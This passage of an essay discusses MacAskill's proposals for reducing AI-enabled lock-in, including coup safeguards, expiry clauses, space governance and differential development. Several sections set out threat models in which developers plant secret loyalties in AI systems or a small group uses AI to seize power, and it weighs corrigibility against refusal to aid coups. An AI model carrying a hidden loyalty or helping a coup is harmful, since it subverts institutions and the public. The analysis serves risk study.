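Some measures would reduce the risk of lock-in without slowing AI much. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. MacAskill summarises three dangers from it in his Forethought essay. Developers could make AI systems loyal to one leader instead of to an institution, or build in secret loyalties that nobody can detect. A small group could also have exclusive access to AI that is exceptionally good at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

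MacAskill suggests ways to recover some of the protection that came from soldiers and officials who could refuse to take part in a coup. AI systems should obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and developers should test whether they do. Strong security should limit what even senior executives can do with a model. Several branches of government should oversee military AI, and an army should buy it from more than one company.

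The last suggestion could make a large difference. Suppose each supplier has a 1 per cent chance of building a secret loyalty into its systems. An army that relies on one supplier then faces a 1 per cent risk of a coup. If it buys from three, and a coup needs two of them to be disloyal to the same plotters, the risk is at most about 0.03 per cent. This reduction is far larger than the 4 in a million that would justify a two-year delay, and it need not delay anything. But the supplier figures are invented, and the calculation is only valid if the suppliers fail independently. One spy with access to all three companies would remove most of the benefit.

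MacAskill finds an argument against the intuition that spreading power is safer. It comes from the earlier model, in which the future's value is the product of five factors. The expected value of about 0.03 assumes that the factors are independent, as they might be if separate groups decided them. If one person decides them all and does equally well on each, the expected value rises to 1/6. The average score on each factor is still 0.5, but high scores now occur together, producing a few very good futures.

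That advantage disappears easily. If the single ruler's scores range from 0 to 0.7 instead of 0 to 1, the expected value falls to about 0.028, slightly below that of the separate groups. MacAskill himself thinks the terrible record of centralised power is a reason to treat the argument with care. The argument also assumes that the ruler's wisdom about one question carries over to all the others, but a brilliant administrator could easily be wrong about the moral status of digital minds.

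### Agreements with an expiry date

If AGI could enforce an agreement indefinitely, the people drafting it will need to include a way for it to end. MacAskill and Assadi suggest renewal clauses for treaties, and MacAskill would extend these to all major new laws and institutions. His model is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members began with interim agreements and after five years started to negotiate permanent ones, which took effect four years later. Because the first terms were temporary, other countries were more willing to join a project led by the United States.

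The same device could address part of Bostrom's worry about pauses that never end. A two-year moratorium that needed a fresh vote to continue would be harder to extend by neglect. But a majority could still renew it every time, and a government that controlled the vote could renew it forever.

It is hard to choose how long an agreement should last, because twenty years would be far too long if AI did a century's worth of research in the first two. MacAskill therefore suggests that some agreements could expire after the world has done a certain amount of computing, which would bring the review forward if AI progress sped up. He also acknowledges that rivals might spend vast resources competing for influence as each renewal approached.

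Expiry dates seem most useful for decisions on questions that nobody yet knows how to answer, such as what rights to give AI systems. They are less attractive for protections that people would want to keep under almost any circumstances. For example, a ban on secret loyalties in military AI should probably not lapse because a legislature missed the deadline to renew it.

### Rules for settling space

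Resources within our solar system could also lock in the distribution of power, as distant star systems could. MacAskill points out that the sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so a country that captured a large share of it could outgrow all the others without using force.

Existing rules barely cover large-scale expansion into space. A 2015 American law lets citizens and companies own the resources they extract from asteroids and other bodies, and the Artemis Accords, which more than 30 countries have signed, are not binding. MacAskill says the relevant officials do not take proposals to govern it seriously, presumably because they think such expansion has almost no chance of happening within 10 to 30 years.

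A rule that imposes no burden today might meet little resistance. It could, for instance, take effect only once the space economy reached 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. Another possibility, which MacAskill credits to Ord, is a clause in a new treaty requiring international agreement for travel beyond the solar system.

Waiting to settle distant space would also lose little. The reachable universe shrinks by about one part in 5 billion a year, so a ten-year ban on leaving the solar system would lose about two parts in a billion of it. If a bad allocation would waste half the future, the ban would only need to make that outcome less likely by more than 4 in a billion to be worthwhile. A permanent ban would lose nearly everything beyond the solar system, so here too an expiry date matters more than the length of the delay. Enforcement could be difficult, since a single unauthorised launch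 might be enough to start a settlement.

### Choosing what to speed up

Differential development could reduce lock-in risk while bringing some benefits sooner. MacAskill would speed up AI that helps people reason and cooperate, such as systems for checking facts, forecasting and advising politicians. Donors could pay for AI systems to study long-term strategy as soon as the systems are good enough at it. He expects governments to adopt these tools slowly because of rules on procurement and data privacy, so removing such barriers might help as much as inventing the tools earlier.

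Helpful and dangerous abilities are often the same. A system that gives a parliament excellent strategic advice could give equally good advice to people planning to dissolve that parliament. Training a model to reason well about philosophy might also make it better at designing its successor. Developers can more easily control who has access. If citizens, courts and opposition parties all have the same adviser as the government, the adviser is less useful for a coup.

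Anthropic's 14-day wait is a small attempt at differential development, because it exempts work on safety and security. Tech Trenches points out that the company decides for itself which research counts as safety work. The boundary is unclear even for an honest company, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer to use and a better research assistant.

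Protective work may also depend on the progress it is supposed to precede. If Amodei is right that alignment researchers could learn little from the models of 2023, then even with more money at the time, they could have learned only part of what they now learn from better models. But people can write rules for space or limits on executive access before the technology exists.

### Whether lock-in should come first

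For someone who accepts the impersonal view and expects a long future, lock-in risk clearly matters more than a year or two of speed. It does not follow that it should dominate every other priority. Extinction also destroys the whole future, however long that would have been, so the length of the future cannot decide between the two. If the same sum of money could lower the probability of extinction by e or the probability of lock-in by l, the work on lock-in is better when

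λ × l > e

With half the future's value at stake, money spent on preventing lock-in has to reduce the risk by more than twice as much as money spent on a risk to all of that value. The comparison depends on what each project can achieve.

Lock-in is neglected, which is a reason to work on it. Many people already work to defend democracy, but MacAskill says few of them study how advanced AI could undermine it, and hardly anyone works on the ownership of other star systems. If each doubling of a field's funding brings the same benefit, an extra pound does ten times as much good in a field with a tenth of the funding. That holds only if the two fields are equally difficult, and some questions are neglected because nobody can see how to make progress on them.

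Tractability is the weakest part of the case. MacAskill warns that he has not examined his proposals deeply and expects many of them to prove misguided or even harmful. This uncertainty lowers their expected value. A project with a 60 per cent chance of reducing the risk by some amount, and a 40 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount, achieves on average only a fifth of the hoped-for reduction. Several of the safeguards against coups are less likely to backfire, because it is hard to see how checking a military system for secret loyalties, for example, would make a dictatorship more likely.

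Some work, such as developing better vaccines, would protect against both extinction and a worse set of values taking hold after a pandemic. A pandemic that killed billions of people without causing extinction could destroy existing democracies, and MacAskill expects the survivors' culture to be less trusting and less open to new moral ideas. He thinks such a pandemic is far more likely than one that kills everyone.

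Elsewhere the aims conflict. A single international project to build superintelligence might be safer than a race, but it would concentrate enormous power. The aims also conflict over how AI systems should behave. Many safety researchers want them to be corrigible, meaning that they let people correct them or switch them off. A perfectly obedient system would be less likely to seize power for itself, but it would also be more useful to a person trying to seize power.

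A partial compromise is to train systems that refuse to help with a coup but never resist being switched off. Refusing a request does not require a system to act against anyone, so it adds little to the danger of an AI takeover. The protection fails if the plotters can retrain the system to obey them, so it is important that no executive or general can retrain it alone.
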